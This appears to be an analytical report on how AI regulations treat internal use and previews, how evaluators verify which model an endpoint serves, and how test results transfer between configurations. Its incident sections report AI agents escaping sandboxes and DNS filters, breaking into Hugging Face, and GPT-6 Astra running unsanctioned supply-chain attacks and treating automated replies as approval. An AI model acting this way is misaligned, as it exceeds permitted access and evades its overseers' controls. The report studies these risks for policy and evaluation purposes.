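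Both laws also require large developers to address internal use separately. Their frameworks must explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also review their safeguards before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks. Developers in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

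Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules. One is that neither law defines "extensively", so it could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. If 2,000 of Tarn's staff use a checkpoint to summarise meetings and 10 engineers use it to launch training runs, the second use is probably more dangerous. But a developer that counts users might review only the first.

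The other two gaps concern changes and verification. Staff may retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools, and the developer decides which changes are large enough to disclose. A system assessed in January could be considerably more capable by March, even if each change looked minor. The state also receives a summary instead of the test data, and has no independent way to check it. California protects certain employees who report concerns, but Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection in RAISE.

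The three-month interval can also be too long. Pistillo cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If Tarn's staff started using a new model the day after one summary went to the state, the public could have the model a month before the next summary.

Tests of a model's public version don't cover its internal use, because companies often configure the model differently for their own staff. Kwon and Casper note that companies use "helpful-only" versions internally, which they design to comply with any request. Staff may also give a model access to the company's private code or let it start training runs, which no customer could do.

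The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would define "deploy" as releasing a system outside the developer's custody. Developers would have to hand over code and weights on request, but the bill's main sanction, a ban on deployment, would not affect a system that never leaves the company.

### The stages compared

The table assumes that Tarn's developer is a large frontier developer and that Tarn-1 exceeds both the EU and state compute thresholds for the most capable models. The New York duties start in 2027.

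| Stage | EU AI Act | California and New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | Not on the market; a notice about training compute may already be due | Not deployed; the framework is due, and in New York a disclosure statement |
| Internal use | Disputed; if covered, the duties for models start | Not deployed; risk assessments and summaries for the state are due |
| Outside testers | Probably not on the market if they only test, but the guidelines have no such example | Not deployed if the primary purpose is evaluation |
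| Selected customers | On the market if any of them is in the EU; documentation, copyright policy and training summary are due | Deployed; the transparency report is due |
| Public preview | On the market, whatever the developer calls it | Deployed, with the same duty if this is the first release |
| General release | Usually no new placement; the provider keeps its documents up to date | A new report only if the developer has substantially modified the model |
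| Downloadable weights | On the market; a free licence doesn't remove the documentation duties from a model with systemic risk | Deployed, since strangers can copy and modify the model |

Readers should therefore check whether a "pre-deployment" test took place before staff began to use the model or only before customers did. In the second case, staff may have spent months using a model that nobody had tested for internal use.

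### Two incidents before release

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI described problems with an unreleased model that it had designed to work alone on difficult tasks for long periods. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, researchers gave it a benchmark on training a small language model quickly and told it to post its scores only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After more than an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that should have blocked outside access, and posted its results on GitHub. On another task it tried to access other models' private solutions and revealed only a few isolated steps of the attempt.

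NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes OpenAI as saying that it "paused internal deployment" of the model. Under California's SB 53, this internal use would not have counted as deployment, because no third party had access. The law's duties on internal use would apply if the model exceeded 10^26 operations, but OpenAI might not have had to report the GitHub post as a "critical safety incident". Most of the incidents SB 53 lists involve death, injury or very large losses. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably argue that posting benchmark scores on a public site does not show such a risk.

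OpenAI retrained the model to keep track of instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then resumed limited internal use. Because both the weights and the safeguards had changed, test results from before the pause may not apply to the configuration staff use now.

The second incident happened during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The Press Trust of India adds that the agent used the gap to query an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause covered far more activities than either state's definition of deployment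 does.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act would probably exclude such a run if it belonged to an entirely new model. But if the research model came from the same pre-training run as a model already on the EU market, the Commission would treat the two as one model, and the provider's duty to assess systemic risk would continue during the new training. News reports about an "internal research model" don't establish which case applies, so a regulator would need to know which pre-training run the model came from.

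An evaluation can also affect outside systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites an incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cyber evaluation. A risk assessment should therefore cover the network access and permissions a model has during training and testing, even if the law treats neither as deployment.

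### Restricted and experimental releases

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 only to selected organisations. If the model exceeds the compute threshold, such a release can count as deployment under California's definition, despite the small number of users and the word "Preview". Whether it does depends on why the organisations have access. An organisation that looks for flaws in its own software is using the model, even if it also sends Anthropic feedback, while one that only measures how well the model can hack is evaluating it. Anthropic published a system card for the model, which counts as a transparency report under SB 53 if it contains the required information.

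The first stage of a staged release can determine when a developer's report is due. OpenAI had labelled GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its cyber capabilities, and on 3 September it began giving a limited set of organisations access to the model. On its launch page, OpenAI promised access over the following days for paying ChatGPT users and through the API. The report California requires was due by 3 September unless the first organisations were mainly evaluating Astra.

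The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, while OpenAI planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through its Daybreak programme. These are separate deployments for a risk assessment because their users and safeguards differ. Changing a filter for Daybreak's users might not count as substantially modifying the model, so OpenAI might not need to publish a new report. But a low success rate for attacks on the public version would not support a claim about Daybreak.

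A developer can also withhold a model before any customer uses it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision avoids the risks of public use, but it doesn't show whether staff can use the model or which tools they can use with it.

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. Google said the card would follow when the model became generally available, but critics objected that the public was already using it. Neither the main EU duties for general-purpose models nor SB 53 applied at the time, since the EU duties started in August 2025 and SB 53 in January 2026.

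The critics' view fits both laws better, since neither has an exception for previews or experimental versions. A developer could still argue in California that it offers a preview mainly to evaluate the model, because it learns from how people use it. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the developer's purpose or the user's counts. But developers also learn from users after a general release, and most people use a chatbot to get answers to their own questions. If a court accepted the argument, a developer could postpone its transparency report for as long as it labeled the model experimental.

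## Establishing what an outside evaluator tested

Most outsiders test a model, whether in preview or on general release, by sending requests to an endpoint and reading the replies, without ever seeing the weights. If an evaluator reports that Tarn-1 refused 98% of dangerous requests, the result applies to whatever the endpoint served that day. The replies may have been affected by filters or a hidden prompt, or may have come from a different model.

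### What an endpoint contains

Even a version name may not identify which weights an evaluator tested. A provider can point "tarn-1" to its newest checkpoint, so a test in March and a repeat in May may use different weights. A dated name such as "tarn-1-2026-03-01" should always refer to the same checkpoint, but the evaluator has to trust the provider on this.

The provider may also have compressed the weights. Tarn-1's 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 200 gigabytes at 4 bits. A company that rents out access to the free download therefore has a financial reason to serve the smaller version, which scores every token slightly differently from the original.

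| Between the evaluator and the weights | What it can change | What the evaluator can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version name | Which checkpoint answers | The name, but not the checkpoint behind it |
| Compressed weights | The score of every token | Nothing, unless the provider discloses the precision |
| Hidden system prompt | Tone, refusals and permitted subjects | Nothing reliable, since a model asked for its prompt may invent one |
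| Filters | Which requests reach the model and which replies come back | An error message if the filter blocks openly, but nothing if it silently replaces a reply |
| Routing | Which model answers | Sometimes a model name in the data that comes with the reply |
| Fallback | Which model answers after a block or a usage limit | The switch, if the provider reports it |
| Sampling defaults | How much replies vary | The settings the evaluator chose, if the endpoint accepts them |

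Some endpoints also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token and some of its alternatives. This gives an evaluator much more to compare than the text alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 providers in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and two others returned none.

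Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models often identified their family and developer correctly, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt identifying three other companies' models as Meta's LLaMA was usually enough to change their answers.

### Comparing two samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical problem. An evaluator collects replies from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Comparing single replies isn't enough, because a model at temperature 1 varies its replies to the same prompt.

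The test measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then combines three averages:

distance = similarity within the trusted sample + similarity within the endpoint's sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

As an invented example, suppose two trusted replies match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint replies match at 14, and a trusted reply and an endpoint reply match at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both samples came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

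To find out whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the evaluator pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. If only 3 of the 1,000 splits give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the evaluator can conclude that the endpoint doesn't match the trusted copy.

Gao and colleagues tried this test on models they had compressed or watermarked. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, it detected the change in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was poor at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A change far too small to matter under the EU's compute criterion can therefore be detectable in a model's ordinary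 text output.

In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four of Meta's Llama models. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as genuine. Even so, 11 of the 31 endpoints (35%) deviated from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A deviation doesn't reveal its cause. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its replies seemed to vary less than those of the original model, which a different sampling setting could produce without any change to the weights. Passing isn't proof of identity either. Together.ai, one of only two providers that disclosed changes of this kind, said it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed. (One of the paper's three authors co-founded Together.ai, which the paper discloses.)

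The test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can download Llama, but an evaluator can usually compare a closed model's endpoint only with that endpoint's earlier replies or with the same model on another platform. If the developer compressed the model on every platform before the first test, neither comparison would reveal the compression.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

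A provider that wants to avoid detection can mix models. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one, or that uses the advertised model only for questions it recognises from benchmarks. Mixing is effective because the distance in Gao's test is proportional to the square of the share of requests substituted. If the provider swaps the model for 20% of requests, the distance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of what a complete swap would produce, and the evaluator needs roughly 25 times as many replies to detect the substitution.

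Cai and colleagues also had less success than Gao and colleagues at detecting compression. On smaller models, the same test usually detected 8-bit weights less than 20% of the time, even without mixing. They then trained text classifiers to tell versions of the same model apart, using 10,000 replies from each version of four models. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different companies' models apart about 98% of the time. So an evaluator can be fairly confident of noticing a different company's model, but not a compressed copy of the right one.

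*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an alternative that, like Gao's test, needs a trusted copy of the model. The evaluator scores a reply from the endpoint and finds its rank among replies from the trusted copy. If the endpoint and the copy run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so too many high or low ranks indicate a difference. The experiments covered quantization, fine-tuning, jailbreaking and complete replacement, and compared the test with older ones on three large public APIs.

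*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many requests an audit needs when a provider swaps models only some of the time. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, q the chance that a substituted reply gives itself away, and δ the chance of missing the swap that the evaluator will accept. One request then exposes the swap with probability εq, and m requests all miss it with a probability of about exp(−εqm). Setting this equal to δ gives

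m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

For a provider that substitutes 10% of requests, with q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, m is about 100. The evaluator may need more, because genuine replies also look suspicious about 5% of the time. The audit could detect 4-bit weights in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only with suitable prompts, and results differed between models. It did not flag small changes in temperature. The method's designers consider this an advantage because an honest provider may adjust its settings, but an evaluator measuring refusals still needs to know the temperature.

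The largest mismatches came from unofficial resellers, which offer cheap access to well-known models in places where the developers don't sell it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They tested eight models at each of three resellers by sending specially written prompts and estimating which known model produced the replies. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this fingerprinting test, and three more differed substantially from the official service.

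On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through all three resellers. Harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly double them. A researcher using one of these endpoints could therefore publish a finding about Gemini's safety that mostly reflected something other than Gemini. Zhang and colleagues note that a fingerprint match makes a substitution likely but doesn't prove it or the reseller's intent, and they don't extend the failure rate to the 14 services they didn't test.

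All these methods infer a model's identity from its behaviour. A trusted execution environment could give direct evidence of which weights are running, because this protected part of a processor can produce a signed record of what it has loaded. Cai and colleagues consider this approach promising, but it works only if providers adopt it.

### Three mismatches the companies confirmed

No audit was needed in the best-known cases, because the company involved acknowledged the difference, although not always at first.

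On 5 April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' replies and vote for the better one (*The Llama 4 herd*, 2025). The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. LMArena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model optimised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's replies in these were longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

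heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. The label was accurate, but it didn't tell readers that the score did not apply to the download. LMArena later added the downloadable version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked 32nd, though the figure comes from a user's social media post.

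OpenAI's o3 changed between its preview and its release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 the preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, within a $10,000 compute limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released in April 2025 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that it did not offer the preview's level of compute. The drop from 76% to 53% therefore combines a change in the weights with a change in compute, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two. The preview's "low compute" setting also differed from the released model's "low" reasoning effort.

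At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or timing out, and 82% of those answers were correct. It solved about 30 puzzles, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard, partly because the model was more likely to solve the puzzles it answered first.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software that serves Claude, which degraded the model's answers in August and September 2025. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August and, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The second made unlikely tokens too probable, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. The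 third could drop the most probable token from consideration.

Although the weights had the same name on every platform, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Evaluators testing agents would have been more likely to encounter the fault than those asking single questions, because an agent makes many requests per task. If each of 20 requests had an independent 16% chance of going to the wrong server, 97% of tasks would include at least one misrouted request. Users who reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so the faults would have affected fewer tasks than this but damaged each one more.

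Anthropic admits that its own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), has entries from September, about a month after the first fault began. Evaluators should therefore check such logs again after publishing their own results.

A similar problem in 2026 affected a product but not the API. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding agent, on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. Between 26 March and 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. A system prompt line limiting reply length, in place from 16 to 20 April, lowered performance on one evaluation by 3%. Someone testing Claude Opus 4.6 through the API in late March would not have seen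 any of these problems.

Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce the complaints. InfoQ (2026) attributes this partly to staff using different builds from customers, and partly to an evaluation suite too narrow to detect a 3% drop. Outsiders would also find such a drop hard to detect. If the drop were from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, an evaluator would need about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. One user, Stella Laurenzo, instead analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, and published the results on GitHub. She found that Claude had previously researched code before changing it, but had shifted to editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm all her claims.

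### What access an evaluator can negotiate

Some evaluators can ask a developer directly about the parts of a system they can't see through an endpoint. METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before release and with access that ordinary customers don't get. The test conditions they obtain and report limit what readers can learn from their results.

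Evaluators who test a model before release may be testing a checkpoint that the developer then trains further. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 2026 policy of the site formerly called LMArena, requires a provider that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the score if it finds a difference. The rule relies on the provider's word, but a false written statement is harder to excuse than an ambiguous label.

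An evaluator who can test a model with its filters off learns more about what someone who stole the weights could do with them. Access to the model's reasoning helps an evaluator tell whether the model failed at a task or declined to try. An evaluator with three days may have to use a standard scaffold, while an evaluator with six weeks can build a better one and fix runs that failed for technical reasons.

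Limits on publication can make the available results unrepresentative. Arena lets providers test several unreleased variants anonymously, sends them the results privately and allows them to withdraw a variant. If a provider tests ten equally good variants and releases the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck. Arena reduces this problem by marking the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

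The four evaluations below show how much these conditions differ.

| Evaluation | What the evaluator reached | What the evaluator knew or controlled | What remained unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Prize, o3-preview, 2024 | An unreleased model at two levels of compute | The puzzles and the compute limit | How close the model was to the later product |
| LMArena, Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | A customised chat version from Meta | The votes and an "Experimental" label | How its weights differed from the download |
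| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 31 public endpoints | Prompts, requested temperature and a trusted copy | Why 11 endpoints deviated |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 24 resellers' endpoints | Prompts and the official APIs for comparison | Which model produced the replies |

### The minimum record

An incomplete record of what was tested weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If an evaluator got working ransomware from an endpoint, the system behind it can write ransomware, whatever its filters or numerical precision, though the reader may not know which model wrote it. If the evaluator got none, each item missing from the record could explain the failure, so the result gives little support to a claim that the model is safe.

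| What to publish | Example for Tarn-1 | What a reader may conclude if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 3–9 September 2026 | Nobody can check the test against updates or incident logs |
| Route and exact name | Developer's own API, "tarn-1-2026-08-20" | The result describes an unidentified endpoint, possibly a reseller's |
| Checkpoint | Developer confirmed in writing that it is the released one | The released model may differ |
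| Precision | 16 bits, according to the developer | The test may have used a compressed copy |
| Prompts and settings | Full system prompt, temperature 1, high effort | Another evaluator can't repeat the test, and a different score may not mean a different model |
| Safeguards | Filters off, refusal training unchanged | A low success rate may be due to the filters or the weights |
| Routing and fallback | None, according to the developer | Some answers may come from another model |
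| Missing runs | 12 of 1,000 timed out and counted as failures | The score may be too high or too low |
| Visible reasoning | Full text | A failure may not show inability |
| Time and effort | Two people for three weeks, five attempts per task | Failure to find a danger is weak evidence |
| Publication terms | Developer could remove trade secrets but not findings | The evaluator may have had to leave out unfavourable results |
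| Saved replies | 250 replies to 25 harmless prompts | Nobody can later test whether the endpoint has changed |

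## Applying a test result to another configuration

Even a complete test record describes only one configuration, and readers often want to know about another. A hospital considering the Tarn chat app might find a good report on the research endpoint, or on the same app at a different hospital. To use either report, it has to assume that the differences between the tested configuration and its own don't affect the results.

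| Inference | What has to be true | What often breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the unfiltered model to the product: "the product is at most this dangerous" | Same weights, strong elicitation, and nothing in the product that makes the harmful task easier | The product adds a terminal, web search or longer runs |
| From the product to the model: "the model won't do this" | Whatever stopped the attempts is in the weights and survives retraining | A filter stopped them |
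| From one deployment to another: "it worked there, so it will work here" | Same configuration, similar requests, similar checks on the output, and a similar amount of use | Different users ask different questions |
| From a simulation to real use: "it would do the same outside" | The model acts the same way whether or not it takes the setting for real | The model notices signs of a test |

### From the unfiltered model to the product

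Developers often test a model with its filters off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports safety benchmarks for the model without system-level safeguards, and its jailbreak tests cover only one layer of protection. A reader might infer that the product, which includes the filters, can only be safer than the tested model.

If 1 in 5 ransomware requests succeeds at the Tarn research endpoint, the success rate in the chat app should be lower, because the app uses the same weights, adds filters and has no tool except web search. We can't infer the same for the coding agent, because it gives Tarn-1 a terminal and lets it correct its own errors. The agent's success rate could exceed 1 in 5 even if its filters block some requests.

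Weak elicitation also makes a test result unreliable as an upper bound on what a product can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the usual compute limits in agent tests changes how capable a model appears. If customers can pay for longer runs than the testers allowed, the product may do things that the model never did in the test.

Test conditions can also make a task easier in some ways and harder in others than it would be in real use. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and had them attack a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Help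 Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), no security staff responded to the attack, and a router error let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. But a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

Easy test conditions make a success less informative and a failure more informative. Astra's success doesn't show that it could get past an alert security team, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Sol's failure is more informative because nobody was defending the network, though Sol might still succeed with a better scaffold.

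A product's ordinary limits can matter as much as its filters. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A service that ended every session after five hours and saved nothing from it would have stopped all 12 runs before they finished.

### What a blocking rate leaves out

Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 40% of attempts and a filter blocks 95% of attempts. Multiplying 40% by the 5% that get through gives a success rate of 2% per attempt.

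This multiplication assumes that the filter is equally likely to block attempts that would have succeeded and attempts that would have failed. The rate could be anywhere from zero, if the model would complete none of the attempts that get through, to 5%, if it would complete all of them. An attacker who disguises a request to get past the filter may also confuse the model, which would push the rate below 2%.

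Even if the 2% figure is right, it doesn't determine how many attackers succeed. If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. But the filter might stop 95% of attackers every time and never stop the other 5%, perhaps because they write in a language it handles badly. Those 5% are almost certain to succeed within 50 attempts, so a randomly chosen attacker's chance is about 5%.

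| How the filter works | Successes among 1,000 attackers | Attackers who succeed at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through | 1,000 | 636 |
| 5% of attackers always get through and the others never do | 1,000 | 50 |
| As in the first row, but the operator closes an account after five blocked attempts | 105 | 99 |

The first two filters have the same blocking rate and let through the same number of successes. If one success is enough to cause the harm, as with a working ransomware program, the first filter is almost 13 times worse. If the harm grows with every output, as with spam, they are about equally bad. The third row shows how much a product's account rules can add to the same filter, assuming attackers can't open new accounts.

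An evaluator can distinguish the first two filters by recording each tester's results separately. With 20 testers making 50 attempts each, both filters would let through 20 attempts on average. With the first filter, about 13 testers would have at least one success. With the second, the successes would usually come from one or two testers, and in 36% of such tests the 20 testers would include nobody the filter misses. The evaluator would then report no successes for a filter that fails completely against 1 attacker in 20.

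OpenAI's system card partly accounts for repeated attempts. In one of its jailbreak tests, Astra passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. By that measure, the first filter in the example, which succeeds 98% of the time on a single attempt, would pass only 36% of the time at n = 50. The 36% figure is more useful for assessing the risk from a persistent attacker.

Attackers also learn from each other, so their attempts aren't independent. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), reports that every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. AISI's testers had needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. That is a large improvement, but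 once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can use it without repeating the search. The share of attackers who always get through could then rise from 5% to a majority until the operator fixes the filter.

### Rare faults at scale

A fault that occurs once in a million responses would occur about 100 times a day in a chatbot that gives 100 million responses a day. A pre-release test of 10,000 responses would miss the fault 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, testers would need about 3 million responses.

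A hospital that gets 2,000 responses a day from the same chatbot would see the fault about once every 500 days, so it would have a 48% chance of going a year without seeing it. A year without the fault would be weak evidence for offering the chatbot to everyone in the country.

The rate also has to come from the same kind of use it is applied to. OpenAI built some of its safety benchmarks from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Suppose a model fails on 3% of such conversations, which account for 1 in 10,000 of the chatbot's 100 million daily responses. The product would then fail on them about 300 times a day, but applying the 3% to all traffic would give an estimate of 3 million failures.

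OpenAI came closer to ordinary use by simulating more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It reports that Astra's runs produced about half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour as Sol's. But customers can't work out from this ratio how many flags to expect. If Sol's rate were, hypothetically, 1 in 1,000, Astra's would be about 1 in 2,000, or about 500 flags in a million similar tasks. Customers' tasks may also differ from those of OpenAI's staff, and a flag doesn't necessarily mean that anyone would have been harmed.

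### From the product to the weights

The filter calculation can also run backwards:

model's success rate = product's success rate / share of attempts that the filters let through

In the Tarn chat app, 1 in 10,000 ransomware requests succeeds. If the filters let through 1 in 2,000, Tarn-1 on its own complies with 1 in 5. If they let through only 1 in 10,000, Tarn-1 complies every time. Unless the app reveals whether the filter or the model stopped each request, a tester who sees only the app can't tell these cases apart, and a low success rate doesn't rule out a model that never refuses.

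Stolen or published weights don't come with the app's filters and monitoring, since, as The Decoder notes, these work only while someone controls who can use the model. Even if a test of the weights alone finds no problem, the result may not apply after someone retrains them. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not withstand fine-tuning. A claim about released weights therefore needs a test in which evaluators try to train the safeguards away.

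If a chat app completes a harmful task in a test, that result applies to stolen weights more reliably than a failure would, because a thief can usually build similar tools. But the result doesn't show that the weights contain the dangerous knowledge. The app might have found it through web search, in which case removing it from the training data wouldn't help.

### From one deployment to another

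Engineers can often apply one machine's failure rate to another because hardware parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Khlaaf argues that this doesn't work for software, whose failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design. The same failure happens whenever the conditions for it are met, and a new deployment can change how often they are met.

Suppose a fictional chat app, Tarn, gives a wrong dose in 0.1% of answers about adults and 2% of answers about children. In a general hospital, where 5% of the questions are about children, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%. In a children's hospital, where 90% are, the rate is 1.81%, about nine times as high, even though the weights, prompt and filters are identical. An assessor could predict the second figure from the first hospital's data only if the test reported the two kinds of question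 separately and the error rate for each stayed the same.

The harm also depends on what happens after the app gives an answer. If pharmacists at the general hospital catch 9 in 10 wrong doses, about 0.02% of answers lead to a wrong dose that nobody corrects. If the children's hospital lets parents use the app at home, the figure could be close to the full 1.81%.

Some products respond differently to different users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of dangerous requests from one account might be flagged, and Astra would then refuse more of those requests than it would from an ordinary customer.

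### AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra's public release, AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders during a cybersecurity exercise. The exercise specified which parts of a network Astra could attack, but in some runs Astra tried to put malicious code into someone else's open-source software to help it solve the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the entire setting, so no real attack took place. AISI turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity, to see what Astra would attempt without them.

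According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), adds that GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended because the model used up its budget before finishing an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

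The result is good evidence that Astra tends to exceed its instructions in this kind of situation, but the rate depends heavily on the situation. AISI used a model to write 100 scenarios, most of which began with a summary of failed earlier attempts. In the 10 scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early tests, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When AISI added one sentence to the prompt saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the figure fell to 4 of 49 (8%). An operator can make that kind of change in minutes, without changing the model's weights.

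The harness also contributed to the result. In the same 10 scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs and always received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated that message as approval in 44% of runs. The rate might be much lower in a product where a person answers the requests, unless that person approves them without reading them.

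AISI's main worry about its result is "simulation awareness". Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes said it was attacking partly because they seemed not to be. Souly and colleagues think this may have contributed to the behaviour, but point out that Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real. Dismissing the result as an effect of the simulation would be rash, because something similar had already happened on the live internet. AISI says it ran seven models through 122 cyber tests in July. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of them. AISI acknowledged that its evaluation design had partly enabled this.

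The September test does not establish how risky the public product is. Souly and colleagues expect OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked much of the behaviour, but didn't measure how much. Most customers also never give Astra a difficult hacking exercise after many failed attempts, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

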